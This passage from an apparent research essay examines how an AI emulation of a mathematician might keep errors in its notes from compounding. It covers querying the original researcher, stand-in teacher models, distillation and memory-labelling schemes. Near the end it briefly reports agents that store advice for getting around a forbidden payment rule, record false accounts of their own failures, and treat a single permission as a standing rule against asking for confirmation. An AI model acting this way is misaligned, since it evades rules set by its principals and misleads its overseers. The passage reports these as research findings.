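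If the original is dead or unwilling, she cannot answer at all, and even complete notebooks are no substitute for her answers.

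## Can fewer questions, or a stand-in for the original, do the same job?

Fewer questions or a stand-in can partly do the same job, but each way of saving the original's time leaves a gap. The emulation can ask her only when it is unsure, but then it won't ask about a false note it is sure of. She can record in advance how she recovers from flawed notes. This has a close parallel in robotics, but nobody appears to have tried it with research. A stronger AI model can also stand in for her. This takes none of her time, but it teaches the emulation to do competent work, which may not be the work she would have done.

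### Asking only when plausible models disagree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) presents an imitator that decides when to ask questions. It learns while it works and never restarts, so it suits a single long project better than DAgger, which uses repeated runs.

The imitator begins with a list of possible models of the demonstrator, the person it imitates. Each model has a weight, which is the probability that it is the right one. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the imitator shifts weight towards the models that predicted the action.

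1. Rank the models by weight. Keep every model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models above it, where α is a small number that the developers choose.
2. Give each possible action the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it.
3. Take an action with these probabilities. They may add up to less than one, and the remainder is the chance of asking the demonstrator to act instead.

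Suppose two models of the mathematician remain. One gives a 60% chance that she looks for a counterexample next and a 40% chance that she attempts a proof, and the other gives 30% and 70%. The imitator looks for a counterexample with probability 30%, attempts a proof with probability 40%, and asks her with the remaining 30%. If both models gave 50% to each, it would never ask, even though she is undecided. Cohen writes in the forum post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* that the imitator should ask when plausible models disagree about the probabilities.

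The weights change only when the demonstrator acts, so the imitator's own choices never count as evidence about which model of her is right. This removes one source of auto-suggestive delusion. But the models' predictions of her next step still depend on the whole history, including everything the imitator wrote.

### What the scheme guarantees

Let w be the starting weight of the correct model. The chance that the imitator ever drops this model from the kept set is at most α/w. If θ with subscript t is the chance of asking at step t and |A| is the number of possible actions, then

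$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^3\right]\;\le\;\frac{|A|}{\alpha^{3}}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right).$$

The sum covers infinitely many steps but stays finite, so the chance of asking must shrink towards zero.

In a toy example, an imitator learns to recommend restaurants in place of a travel agent whose three clients leave if the choices stop matching their tastes. It starts with about half a million possible models of the agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked about 487 questions per run, and no client ever left. Three steps in eight involved a recommendation, and it asked about roughly 4% of those. The theorem's limit for this example is around 10^50 if all the models start with equal weight, so the theorem shows that the questions die out but is little help in estimating how soon.

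At a rate of 4%, a fast emulation that takes 12,000 steps a week would still ask 480 questions, but the original could answer only 240 at ten minutes each. Cohen and colleagues describe an earlier method that would save her some reading. Once that imitator starts asking, it continues until its estimated error is well below the level that triggered the first question. This takes more questions in total but interrupts the demonstrator less often.

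By the main theorem, an event that would have been very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout stays unlikely when the imitator takes over. For an emulation, such an event might be writing a log that lists an unchecked theorem as proved, if the original would almost never do so. But the guarantee is weak, because once an event is rare enough, squaring its probability under the demonstrator lowers the bound on its probability under the imitator only about eightfold. With two possible actions, w = 0.01, α = 0.0001 and a run of 100 steps, the bound falls below 1 only for events whose probability under the demonstrator has almost 1.6 million zeros after the decimal point.

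A related result, which bears more directly on compounding, bounds how far the imitator's whole runs can diverge from the demonstrator's. The bound grows with the number of steps to the power of two thirds, so it is only about four times as high for a run eight times as long.

These results require the list to include a correct model of the demonstrator, which Cohen and colleagues admit is often unrealistic. If it doesn't, the models that are kept can all agree and still be wrong. The results about rare events and whole runs also require the demonstrator and the environment to respond to an action the same way no matter who took it. The mathematician would probably break this condition, because she has more reason to check a theorem if she knows the emulation recorded it.

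### A confident false note

In the third session of the colouring example, the summary lists the splitting theorem as proved. Suppose three plausible models of the mathematician predict that she will extend the theorem with probability 90%, 93% and 95%, and that she will otherwise check it. The imitator then extends it with probability 90%, checks it with probability 5% and asks her with probability 5%. Even if it asks, she may look at the same summary and tell it to extend the theorem.

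A question would have been much more useful in the second session, when the emulation changed "Four colours seem to be enough" to "Since four colours are enough". If plausible models of her differed on whether to keep the doubt, the imitator would probably ask, and she would still have the words "checked up to nine points" in front of her. But this works only if developers treat the wording of a note as a step that can trigger a question.

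Other triggers for asking have the same weakness. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) studies an agent that tries to avoid disaster nearly as well as a human mentor while asking less and less often. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent acts alone when its situation is close to one it has already asked about, and otherwise asks. A summary that lists a false theorem looks much like one that lists a true theorem, so the agent could easily treat the false one as familiar and act without asking.

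Developers might instead use a language model's uncertainty about its next words to decide when to ask a question. But *Teacher Should Think Ahead* (2026) found that when one model continued text that another had begun, its uncertainty generally fell as it went on. If an emulation behaves the same way, it will ask fewer questions towards the end of a long entry, whether or not the entry is right.

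### Recording recoveries in advance

Robots can learn to recover from mistakes without asking the expert anything during or after training. In work on continuous control, Zhang and colleagues add a small random push to each of the expert's actions during demonstrations. The expert has to correct the effects, so the recordings contain many small recoveries. The learner trains on a mixture of disturbed and undisturbed runs, using the actions the expert intended before any push was added.

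With this data, the learner's error over a run is at most proportional to the number of steps times its error on the recordings, so it no longer grows exponentially. The proof assumes that the system responds smoothly and that the expert recovers from small disturbances. Random pushes are enough because the system amplifies the dangerous ones, so the expert demonstrates recovery most often where the learner's errors would grow fastest.

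On a simulated running robot, large enough pushes made behaviour cloning about as good as methods that repeatedly query the expert. But when the learner trained on the pushed actions as if the expert had intended them, it did catastrophically badly. Training only on runs with pushes also leaves an error that more data cannot remove.

The equivalent in research would be to give the original researcher deliberately flawed notes and record how she works from them. An experimenter could take one of her old logs, delete "checked up to nine points", and ask her to do the next twenty steps. The emulation would train on her steps but not on the altered entry. It would also need plenty of unaltered logs, or it might learn that every log contains a false claim and spend its time rechecking.

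This has some advantages over DAgger. The original carries out her own steps and sees the results, unlike the students who marked corrections on videos of a robot. She reads each log once and can then do many steps from it. She could also do all the work before anyone has built the emulation, which matters if she is old or ill. A hundred altered logs, with an hour of reading and twenty ten-minute steps for each, would take her about 11 weeks, and some of that work would produce real research.

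Choosing which flaws to plant would be the hard part. Random changes to a log mostly produce typos and wrong numbers, and no mathematical method turns these into the plausible, unsupported claims that cause the harm. Developers could copy flaws from the logs of an early emulation, but later versions would make different mistakes. The original would also have to work without knowing which logs the developers had altered. If she still missed a planted flaw, the emulation would learn to miss it too, so it would match her without becoming more correct.

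### Committing to several steps at a time

Zhang and colleagues also study action chunking, in which a robot looks at its surroundings, chooses several actions and carries them all out before looking again. A robot that reacts to every small deviation may react wrongly and make the deviation larger. If the system is stable on its own, ignoring small disturbances for a while gives them time to fade.

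Under that condition, and with long enough chunks, the error over a run is at most a constant multiple of the error on the expert's data, however long the run. Fairly short chunks are enough, but the robot has to carry out each one in full, and planning several actions but looking again after the first does not help. In a simulated tool-hanging task, slightly longer chunks greatly improved the success rate. Chunking was disastrous on the running robot, which is unstable without constant feedback.

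An emulation could do something similar by reading its notes once, listing ten networks to test, and testing all ten before it rereads its comments. A hasty remark about the first network could not affect the choice of the tenth. This seems sensible for a batch of separate cases. But if the list depends on a false claim in the notes, all ten tests depend on it too, and the error does not fade. The second test might also find a network that needs five colours, and the emulation would not change its plan until after the tenth. The robot theorem covers neither case, and nobody appears to have tested chunking on an emulation.

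### A stronger model takes over

The expert in the coding experiments by Lauffer and colleagues was already a stand-in of this kind, a stronger model that took over from a weaker one at a random turn between 0 and 30. In one run, the weaker model failed to find the bug in 29 turns, and the stronger one then found and fixed it. On one set of training problems, 62.3% of these shared runs succeeded, compared with 36% when the weaker model worked alone.

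Some runs that passed the tests were still bad examples to train on. Lauffer and colleagues also removed runs in which a model repeated the same action three times or read files twenty times in a row. These were only 3.6% of the runs with the larger model, and all of them had ended in a correct fix. Yet leaving them in lowered the trained model's success rate from 40% to 36.4%.

In *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer points out that a weaker model's run can differ greatly from the expert's without any mistake, simply because the weaker model takes another approach. In an emulation, having a stronger model take over also causes this kind of divergence. If it takes over a project at step 15, the training data from then on shows how the stronger model would finish the project, rather than how the emulated researcher would.

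### A stronger model grades every word

In on-policy distillation, the stronger model, called the teacher, does not act. The weaker model, the student, does the task, and the teacher grades each word the student writes:

$$\text{score}=\log\frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(\text{word}\mid\text{text so far})}{p_{\text{student}}(\text{word}\mid\text{text so far})}.$$

Training makes words with positive scores more likely and words with negative scores less likely. Like DAgger, this corrects the student in situations it reached itself, and it takes little compute because the teacher only reads the student's text. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* reports that the developers of Qwen3 used this method to reach 74.4% on a set of competition mathematics problems with 1,800 hours of processor time, compared with 67.6% for reinforcement learning with 17,920 hours. However, *Rethinking Self-Distillation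 for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) found that well-tuned training on the teachers' own text could do comparably well.

A grader can miss an error that follows predictably from the text before it, as an example from Thinking Machines shows. The student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as arithmetic, but the answer is zero because the ice melts. The teacher gave low scores to the words that began the wrong approach, but not to the wrong answer that followed. Similarly, a stand-in grading the emulation's third session would probably approve of extending a theorem that the summary lists as proved.

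A teacher can even give high scores to moves it would avoid itself. In *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer*, Zhao and Yu (2026) found the points where a student's reasoning differed most from its teacher's and had the teacher continue from each point eight times.

| Task | Student finished | Teacher finished after taking over |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Household tasks | 39.9% | 44.2% |
| Shopping | 6.1% | 10.2% |
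| Science experiments | 18.6% | 27.5% |

When the teacher took over from the student, it did better than the student did from the same point. But when it only graded, it didn't penalize the student's hesitation, because one more look around seems reasonable at any given moment. Students trained on these grades ran out of turns in at least a third of their tests. Zhao and Yu improved the grades by showing the teacher one of its own successful takeovers and training a copy of the teacher to grade as if it had seen one. An emulation that always tests one more network could also get good grades, because each extra test seems reasonable on its own.

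The student's text can also mislead a teacher. *Know When to Stop, Where to Restart* (Gui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied customer-service tasks and found that as a teacher read further into a student's reply, it assigned higher probability to the student's words, and its scores became worse at separating right from wrong. This trend did not appear across turns, because the prompt left out the student's earlier reasoning. Instead, the teacher's scores dropped at the student's first wrong action and stayed lower.

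*TCOD* (2026) and *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026) instead describe a gap between teacher and student that grows steadily over a run. These findings may be compatible, since the average gap over many runs rises gradually if the first error comes at a different time in each run. But a wrong action in customer service usually has visible effects, while a false lemma may have no visible effects for weeks.

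Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay*, call the underlying problem a "prefix trap". The student most needs advice in situations it reached itself, but the teacher's advice is less reliable there. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found the same in mathematics, where teachers continuing a wrong solution reached a correct answer much less often when they were given more of it. A stand-in therefore protects less well against an old error than against a new one.

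### What does the stand-in correct towards?

Even a perfect stand-in would correct the emulation towards competent work rather than towards this particular person's work. Suppose the original starts 30% of her proofs with a geometric argument, the emulation 25%, and a stronger model only 2%. The table compares the score each first move gets from the stand-in with the score it would get if the original could grade it by the same formula.

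| First move | Original | Emulation | Stand-in | Score from the original | Score from the stand-in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Geometric argument | 30% | 25% | 2% | +0.18 | −2.53 |
| Calculation | 70% | 75% | 98% | −0.07 | +0.27 |

The original would move the emulation slightly towards geometry, while the stand-in moves it strongly away. *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that this kind of training strongly penalises anything the teacher would be unlikely to produce. The moves that make a researcher unusual are unlikely for nearly everyone else, so they are probably among the first things the training removes.

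A benchmark might not reveal a change in how an emulation works. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes an experiment in which the student model picked up its teacher's habit of reasoning more briefly, while its performance stayed the same.

Giving the stand-in the original's papers to read would not solve this, because if a stronger model could predict her well from her papers, developers could use that model as the emulation. A more promising approach would adapt a technique described in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026), in which a model acts as its own teacher using extra information. One copy of the emulation could read the notebook the original kept during a project and grade another copy that works on the same project without it. This would correct the working copy towards her without taking any of her time. But it needs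 a full notebook, and even a full notebook is a poor guide once the copy's work diverges from hers.

### Training on results

Reinforcement learning has the same drawback as a stand-in. It may explain why reasoning models resisted self-conditioning in the running-sum experiment, and retraining on real outcomes can teach a model not to rely on its own guesses. But a reward for proving theorems reinforces any method that proves them, including methods the original researcher always refused to use.

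Cohen and Hutter's argument that imitators are probably safe is less reassuring about an emulation that developers have also trained to get results, even if that training stopped its errors from compounding.

A common compromise is to reward results but penalise the model for moving away from an imitator. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) argues that an ordinary imitator is a weak restraint. It gives some probability to strange actions because it cannot rule out that the person would take them, and a model trained for reward can exploit this. The cautious imitator designed by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda is a stronger restraint, because it gives an action no more than the lowest probability assigned by any of its plausible models of the person. The 2024 paper sums up this stricter rule as "Don't do anything I *might* never do". However, the person may have to go on answering questions,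 which a stand-in or a reward was meant to avoid.

| Method | Cost to the original | Corrects towards | Errors it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions when models disagree | Reading and answering, less often over time | The original | False notes that every plausible model accepts |
| Recoveries from flawed notes | Perhaps 11 weeks, before the emulation starts | The original | Flaws that nobody planted or that she overlooks |
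| Stronger model as stand-in | None | The stronger model | Plausible false notes, and good work that is unlike hers |
| Reward for results | None | Whatever the reward measures | Errors no test detects, and good work that is unlike hers |

Developers could combine these methods. If four in five of the 4,000 corrections in the DAgger example were for slips that any competent mathematician would fix, a stand-in could handle those and leave the original with 800 answers, or a little over three weeks' work at ten minutes each. But someone would have to decide which corrections were for slips. A stand-in would probably call it a slip when she stops to search for a five-colour network even though the theorem is already listed as proved.

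## Can the notes be handled so that errors do not build up?

Developers can stop many errors from spreading by changing what an emulation writes, keeps and rereads, without changing the model. But most of these measures miss errors that every session would make again, and strict limits on what stays in the notes also discard results that later work needs.

### Waking on the same morning

One option is the restart scheme from the comments on John Wentworth's post about human mimicry, in which the emulated researcher keeps waking on the same day with only her written record. In a more realistic version, the emulated date advances with the real one. The model can occasionally check its predictions with the real researcher.

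The commenter mainly wanted to avoid asking for text from the distant future, but a restart also limits some compounding. It clears anything in the working context that never reached the record, such as a failed method or a habit of repeating the same search. Gemma 3 did better on the running-sum task when it saw only its latest turns, probably for a similar reason. But everything in the record passes to the next session. The emulation in the colouring example already restarts between sessions, and the claim about four colours survived because it was in the log.

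Suppose again that one step in a thousand takes the emulation off the path and that it never recovers within a session. Without restarts, it spends about 368 of 1,000 steps off the path. With a restart every 50 steps, this falls to about 25 if no error reaches the record. It rises to about 70 if one error in ten reaches the record and stays there, and to about 223 if half do. Even the shortest possible sessions would only reduce these last two figures to 48 and 213.

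A restart also gives the emulation a clearer target. It has to predict what the mathematician would do on one particular morning with this record in front of her, without guessing how years of work would have changed her. But she has never woken up to 300 pages of her own work that she can't remember, so her papers contain no example of how she would treat such a record.

### What rewriting loses

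A record of all previous work eventually becomes too long to reread. The agent in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), which looked for better neural network designs, had to read its whole research log after every restart. Once the log became too long for the agent to attend to effectively, it also wrote a short document of "empirical laws", which it regenerated from time to time and read along with the log.

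Qualifications easily disappear when notes are summarized. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) warns that condensing notes can turn a hedged finding into an unhedged one and leave no trace. Suppose the notes contain the qualification "checked up to nine points", and each full rewrite has a 95% chance of keeping it. After 20 rewrites, the chance that it survives is about 36%. If each update instead rewrites only one entry in 20, chosen at random, the chance after 20 updates is about 95%.

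Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, observed a much more sudden loss. In their example, an agent did everyday computer tasks, such as handling email and files, and rewrote all its notes at every step. At step 60, the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it achieved with no notes.

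Their remedy is to keep the notes as a list of separate items and make only small edits. Each item has counters for how often it helped or misled the agent. One copy of the model does the task, another draws lessons from the outcome, and a third turns the lessons into new items. An ordinary program then adds the new items to the list, so no model rewrites the whole list. On the same kind of task, the system succeeded 76.2% of the time with small edits and 67.3% without them.

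Small edits preserve false items as well as true ones, so the system still needs reliable feedback. When it labelled figures in financial reports and updated its notes as it went, its accuracy rose from 70.7% to 76.7% with access to the right answers but fell to 67.3% without them. On a financial calculation task, it improved even without the answers. Adding a deliberately harmful lesson at every fifth update lowered accuracy only from 78.3% to 76.1%, but adding one at every update lowered it below the level without notes.

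If an agent never deletes anything from its notes, they come to contradict themselves. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) examined the notes of agents playing puzzle games. The agents added corrections but left the mistaken claims in place, so a correction took effect only if the agent reread the file. They could work around the contradictions because a raw log of each game was kept separately from the notes, and about 40% of the programs they wrote opened that log. An emulation would need a similar record, such as the saved output of every program it ran.

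### Keeping the data and discarding the conclusions

A stricter rule would keep only the raw log. In the colouring example, the emulation would save the list of networks it had tested and delete "Four colours seem to be enough." The second session would then have to draw its own conclusion from a list that visibly stops at nine points. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), which describes four attempts at autonomous research, uses a looser version of this rule. It instructs the agent to write a new entry for each session, record what it did and why, leave out plans, and never summarise or overwrite earlier entries.

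Wang and colleagues, who found that agents did better when they discarded their rules after each task, also compared four kinds of memory across three models and three sets of tasks. The most successful agents kept records of past runs, drew fresh guidance from them when it seemed useful, and then deleted that guidance. They succeeded 59.9% of the time on average, compared with 53.5% for agents that reread the records directly. Agents that kept only their conclusions succeeded 49.0% of the time, and those that kept both records and conclusions succeeded 49.3% of the time, so adding conclusions to the records lowered the success rate.

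Under this rule, the emulation has to repeat work. An agent can quickly work out again how to find a mug in a simulated kitchen, but proving the splitting theorem again might take a week. The rule is also hard to apply in mathematics, because a proof is both a record of what the emulation did and a conclusion.

Deleting a belief from the notes also leaves its effect on the data in place. The emulation's third session stopped looking for networks that need five colours, so a later session that read only the data would find no such networks and might well reach the same belief.

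### Marking where each entry came from

The emulation could instead keep its conclusions and label every entry as observed, derived or merely asserted. The log from the colouring example would then look like this:

| Entry | Label | Rests on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No network with up to nine points needs five colours | Observed | Saved output of a program |
| Four colours are enough for the whole family | Asserted | A guess from the nine-point result |
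| The splitting theorem | Derived | The assertion that four colours are enough |

A derived entry is only as secure as the weakest entry it depends on, so the labels could show in the third session that the splitting theorem was still conditional. They also give the model some of the information it needs to treat its own statements as interventions, which contain no evidence beyond the work behind them. The model would have to learn to use the labels, though, because the mathematician's own papers have none.

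*Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) proposes similar labels for observations, attributed reports and hypotheses. It keeps these labels separate from whether an entry is in the store, since storing an entry doesn't make it true. Links between entries also help with corrections. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) found that correcting only the original entry leaves the conclusions drawn from it out of date. The longer the correction took to arrive, the worse this did compared with repairing everything that depended on the entry. If the emulation found in its tenth session that some network needs five colours, it would have to reopen the splitting theorem and everything built on it.

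Labels are quick to write, but the emulation writes them itself and could mark a test as observed without having run it. Saved evidence makes a false label easier to catch. The research agent in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) stores each claim with its evidence and notes whether the claim is exploratory. A single program can then regenerate all the reported numbers without calling a model.

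An accurate citation can still mislead. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) describes an entry that matched the passage it cited but that the fuller history did not support. Similarly, an emulation might correctly cite its nine-point output but overlook a bug in the program that it recorded two days later. A reader can also ignore a limit that is plainly stated in the notes. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), agents turned remarks such as "go ahead, no need to check with me" into general rules against asking for confirmation. They did this both when writing notes and when reading notes that had kept the original scope.

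Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, tested source labels in a very simple setting. An agent answered the same question about an invented company 150 times. Each time, it saw eight records drawn at random from its store, then added its answer to the store. In the main test, nine of the ten starting records were false. Of 220 runs with five fairly small models, 173 ended with a majority of false records, usually an overwhelming one, and 39 ended with less than a third false.

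Chance in the first few steps greatly affected the outcome. In two runs by the same model, the agent first saw seven false records and one true one. In one run it happened to write the true figure, and the share of false records eventually fell to 7%. In the other it wrote the false figure, and the share rose to 99%.

Labelling the source of each record made a difference only when the label was correlated with the truth. The label "written by the emulation" would therefore help little in a log where the emulation wrote everything. The label "observed" is more useful if the observations are more reliable than the assertions.

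### Deriving a result again

Another safeguard is to have a fresh session work out a result again before other sessions rely on it. That session should see only the question, such as "How many colours does this family need?", and not the earlier answer, because seeing a wrong solution can mislead even a model that recognises the solution as wrong. This at least doubles the work on each result, and it misses any error that both sessions make.

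Suppose 60% of lemmas are true and every session accepts the true ones. One false lemma in ten has a flaw that no session ever notices. For the rest, each session has an independent 20% chance of missing the flaw. The chance that k sessions all accept a false lemma is then

$$0.1+0.9\times0.2^k.$$

The table compares this with sessions that miss flaws equally often but always independently.

| Sessions that accept the lemma | Chance it is true, with a shared blind spot | Chance it is true, with independent errors |
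| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 84% | 84% |
| 2 | 92% | 95% |
| 5 | 94% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 94% | Almost 100% |

A second session is worth having, but going from five sessions to 100 adds essentially nothing, because the only false lemmas that still pass after five are those that every session accepts.

Language models share many errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated that a panel of nine models was worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Better models may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of more accurate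 models were more likely to agree when both were wrong.

Sessions of one emulation probably share even more errors than those panels of different models do, especially if the emulation is faithful. If the mathematician trusts small cases too much, every faithful session will also trust the nine-point result too much.

Requiring agreement can even entrench an error. When Chen and colleagues admitted only records that agreed with the majority, stores that began mostly false ended about 99% false with every model, because the rule kept out the corrections.

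Checking with different models should reduce the shared errors. In *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026), several models attempt a task, a separate model draws the lesson, and a panel must approve it unanimously before it enters memory. This should catch an agent that excuses its own mistake. In the paper's example, the rules forbid a payment method, but when its payment fails, the agent blames the order of its steps and stores advice to reorder them and try again. A reviewer that only accepts or rejects results would probably change an emulation's way of working less than a stand-in that takes over its work. But a unanimous panel might still reject a sound argument because it is unusual, and such arguments may be the reason for emulating this mathematician.

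### Admitting an entry only after an outside check

An outside check can catch errors that all the sessions share. In *Organon* (2026), an agent packing circles into a space stored its best solution only after a check independent of the program that produced it, so later attempts could safely build on that solution. For a lemma, the equivalent is a proof checker such as Lean. An experiment could confirm the four-colour claim for networks of up to nine points but not for the whole family.

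Someone has to translate each proof into a form the checker can read, and a mistake in the translation can produce a correct proof of the wrong statement. Much of a research log has no formal version, so no checker can confirm, for example, that a family of networks looks promising or that an argument seems too complicated to be right. A strict rule would remove such remarks, although they may show more of the mathematician's judgment than her lemmas do.

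Where no decisive check exists, developers have to rely on weaker rules, which can reject most true claims. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, had teams of six agents share a memory of claims from fictional sources, some of them false. Another copy of the model then answered questions using only that memory. Rules that required two independent sources admitted 12% to 31% of the false claims, depending on the model, but only 5% to 13% of the true ones. A rule that required an authoritative source did better, admitting 12% to 16% of false claims and 13% to 48% of true ones. However, it failed when a reworded copy of a false claim was labelled as an official document, and the answering model then repeated the claim in 70% of tests.

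When the memory contained one false claim and nothing to contradict it, the answering model repeated the claim 97% to 99% of the time. When a true claim was stored beside the false one, the model gave only the false answer in 15% of tests. Li and colleagues found that a true claim gave less protection when several false claims had accumulated. Still, the result suggests that an emulation should write its doubts next to the claim they concern, so that a later session sees both.

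Early checks also help more than late ones. Chen and colleagues made 15 of the agent's 150 new records true. A false majority remained in 20% of runs when those true records came first, 33% when they were evenly spread and 40% when they came last, compared with 47% without them. Each condition had only 15 runs, but the order was the same in a much larger test.

This is partly because true records dilute false ones more when the store is small. Adding 15 true records to a store of ten, nine of them false, lowers the false share from 90% to 36%. Adding them to 145 records that are 90% false lowers it only to about 82%. A research log covers more than one question, but its first definitions and lemmas also affect most of what comes later. If the real mathematician can be consulted only occasionally, as in the restart scheme, most of her time should probably go to the early sessions.

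### What forgetting would cost

Research accumulates through notes, so a rule that keeps errors out of later sessions can also block discoveries. Suppose a theorem needs ten results, each built on the one before and taking 20 steps, and a session lasts 100 steps. An emulation that discards its conclusions after every session will never get past the fifth result, but one that keeps them could finish in the second session.

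Imperfect notes are often better than none. In Wang and colleagues' study, agents that kept only their conclusions did worse than agents with any of the other three memory designs, but they still succeeded 49.0% of the time, compared with an average of 40.6% for agents without any memory. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026), agents returned to 185 tasks they had previously got wrong. Those that stored a lesson after repairing a mistake solved 18.9% of the tasks in all three later encounters, compared with 9.7% for agents that simply tried again. But *Honest Lying* (2026) found that agents sometimes stored false explanations of their failures and kept acting on them, and that in some environments they would have done better with no memory.

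A stricter filter makes each entry more reliable but leaves fewer entries. Suppose the emulation considers 100 lemmas, 60 of them true. A lenient filter that admits 90% of true lemmas and 10% of false ones leaves 54 true and four false. A strict filter that admits 30% of true lemmas and 1% of false ones leaves 18 true and, on average, fewer than one false. But if a theorem needs five particular true lemmas, the chance that all five are in the notes is 59% with the lenient filter and 0.2% with the strict one.

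The emulation can often keep an idea without treating it as established. It could replace "Four colours seem to be enough" with "Are four colours always enough? No counterexample up to nine points; nobody has looked further." In a later session, it would still have the conjecture and would know that nobody had searched beyond nine points. *Epi* (2026) describes a research agent that similarly records dead ends along with the reasons for abandoning them. The agent can then judge in a later session whether a reason still applies.

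The mathematician may not keep notes this way. Perhaps she writes conjectures as if they were facts, and that confidence drives her to prove them. An experimenter could give her two versions of the same log some months apart, one that marks conjectures as conjectures and one that states them as facts, and compare what she does next. If the careful version led her to different problems, careful notes would make her emulation more reliable but less like her.
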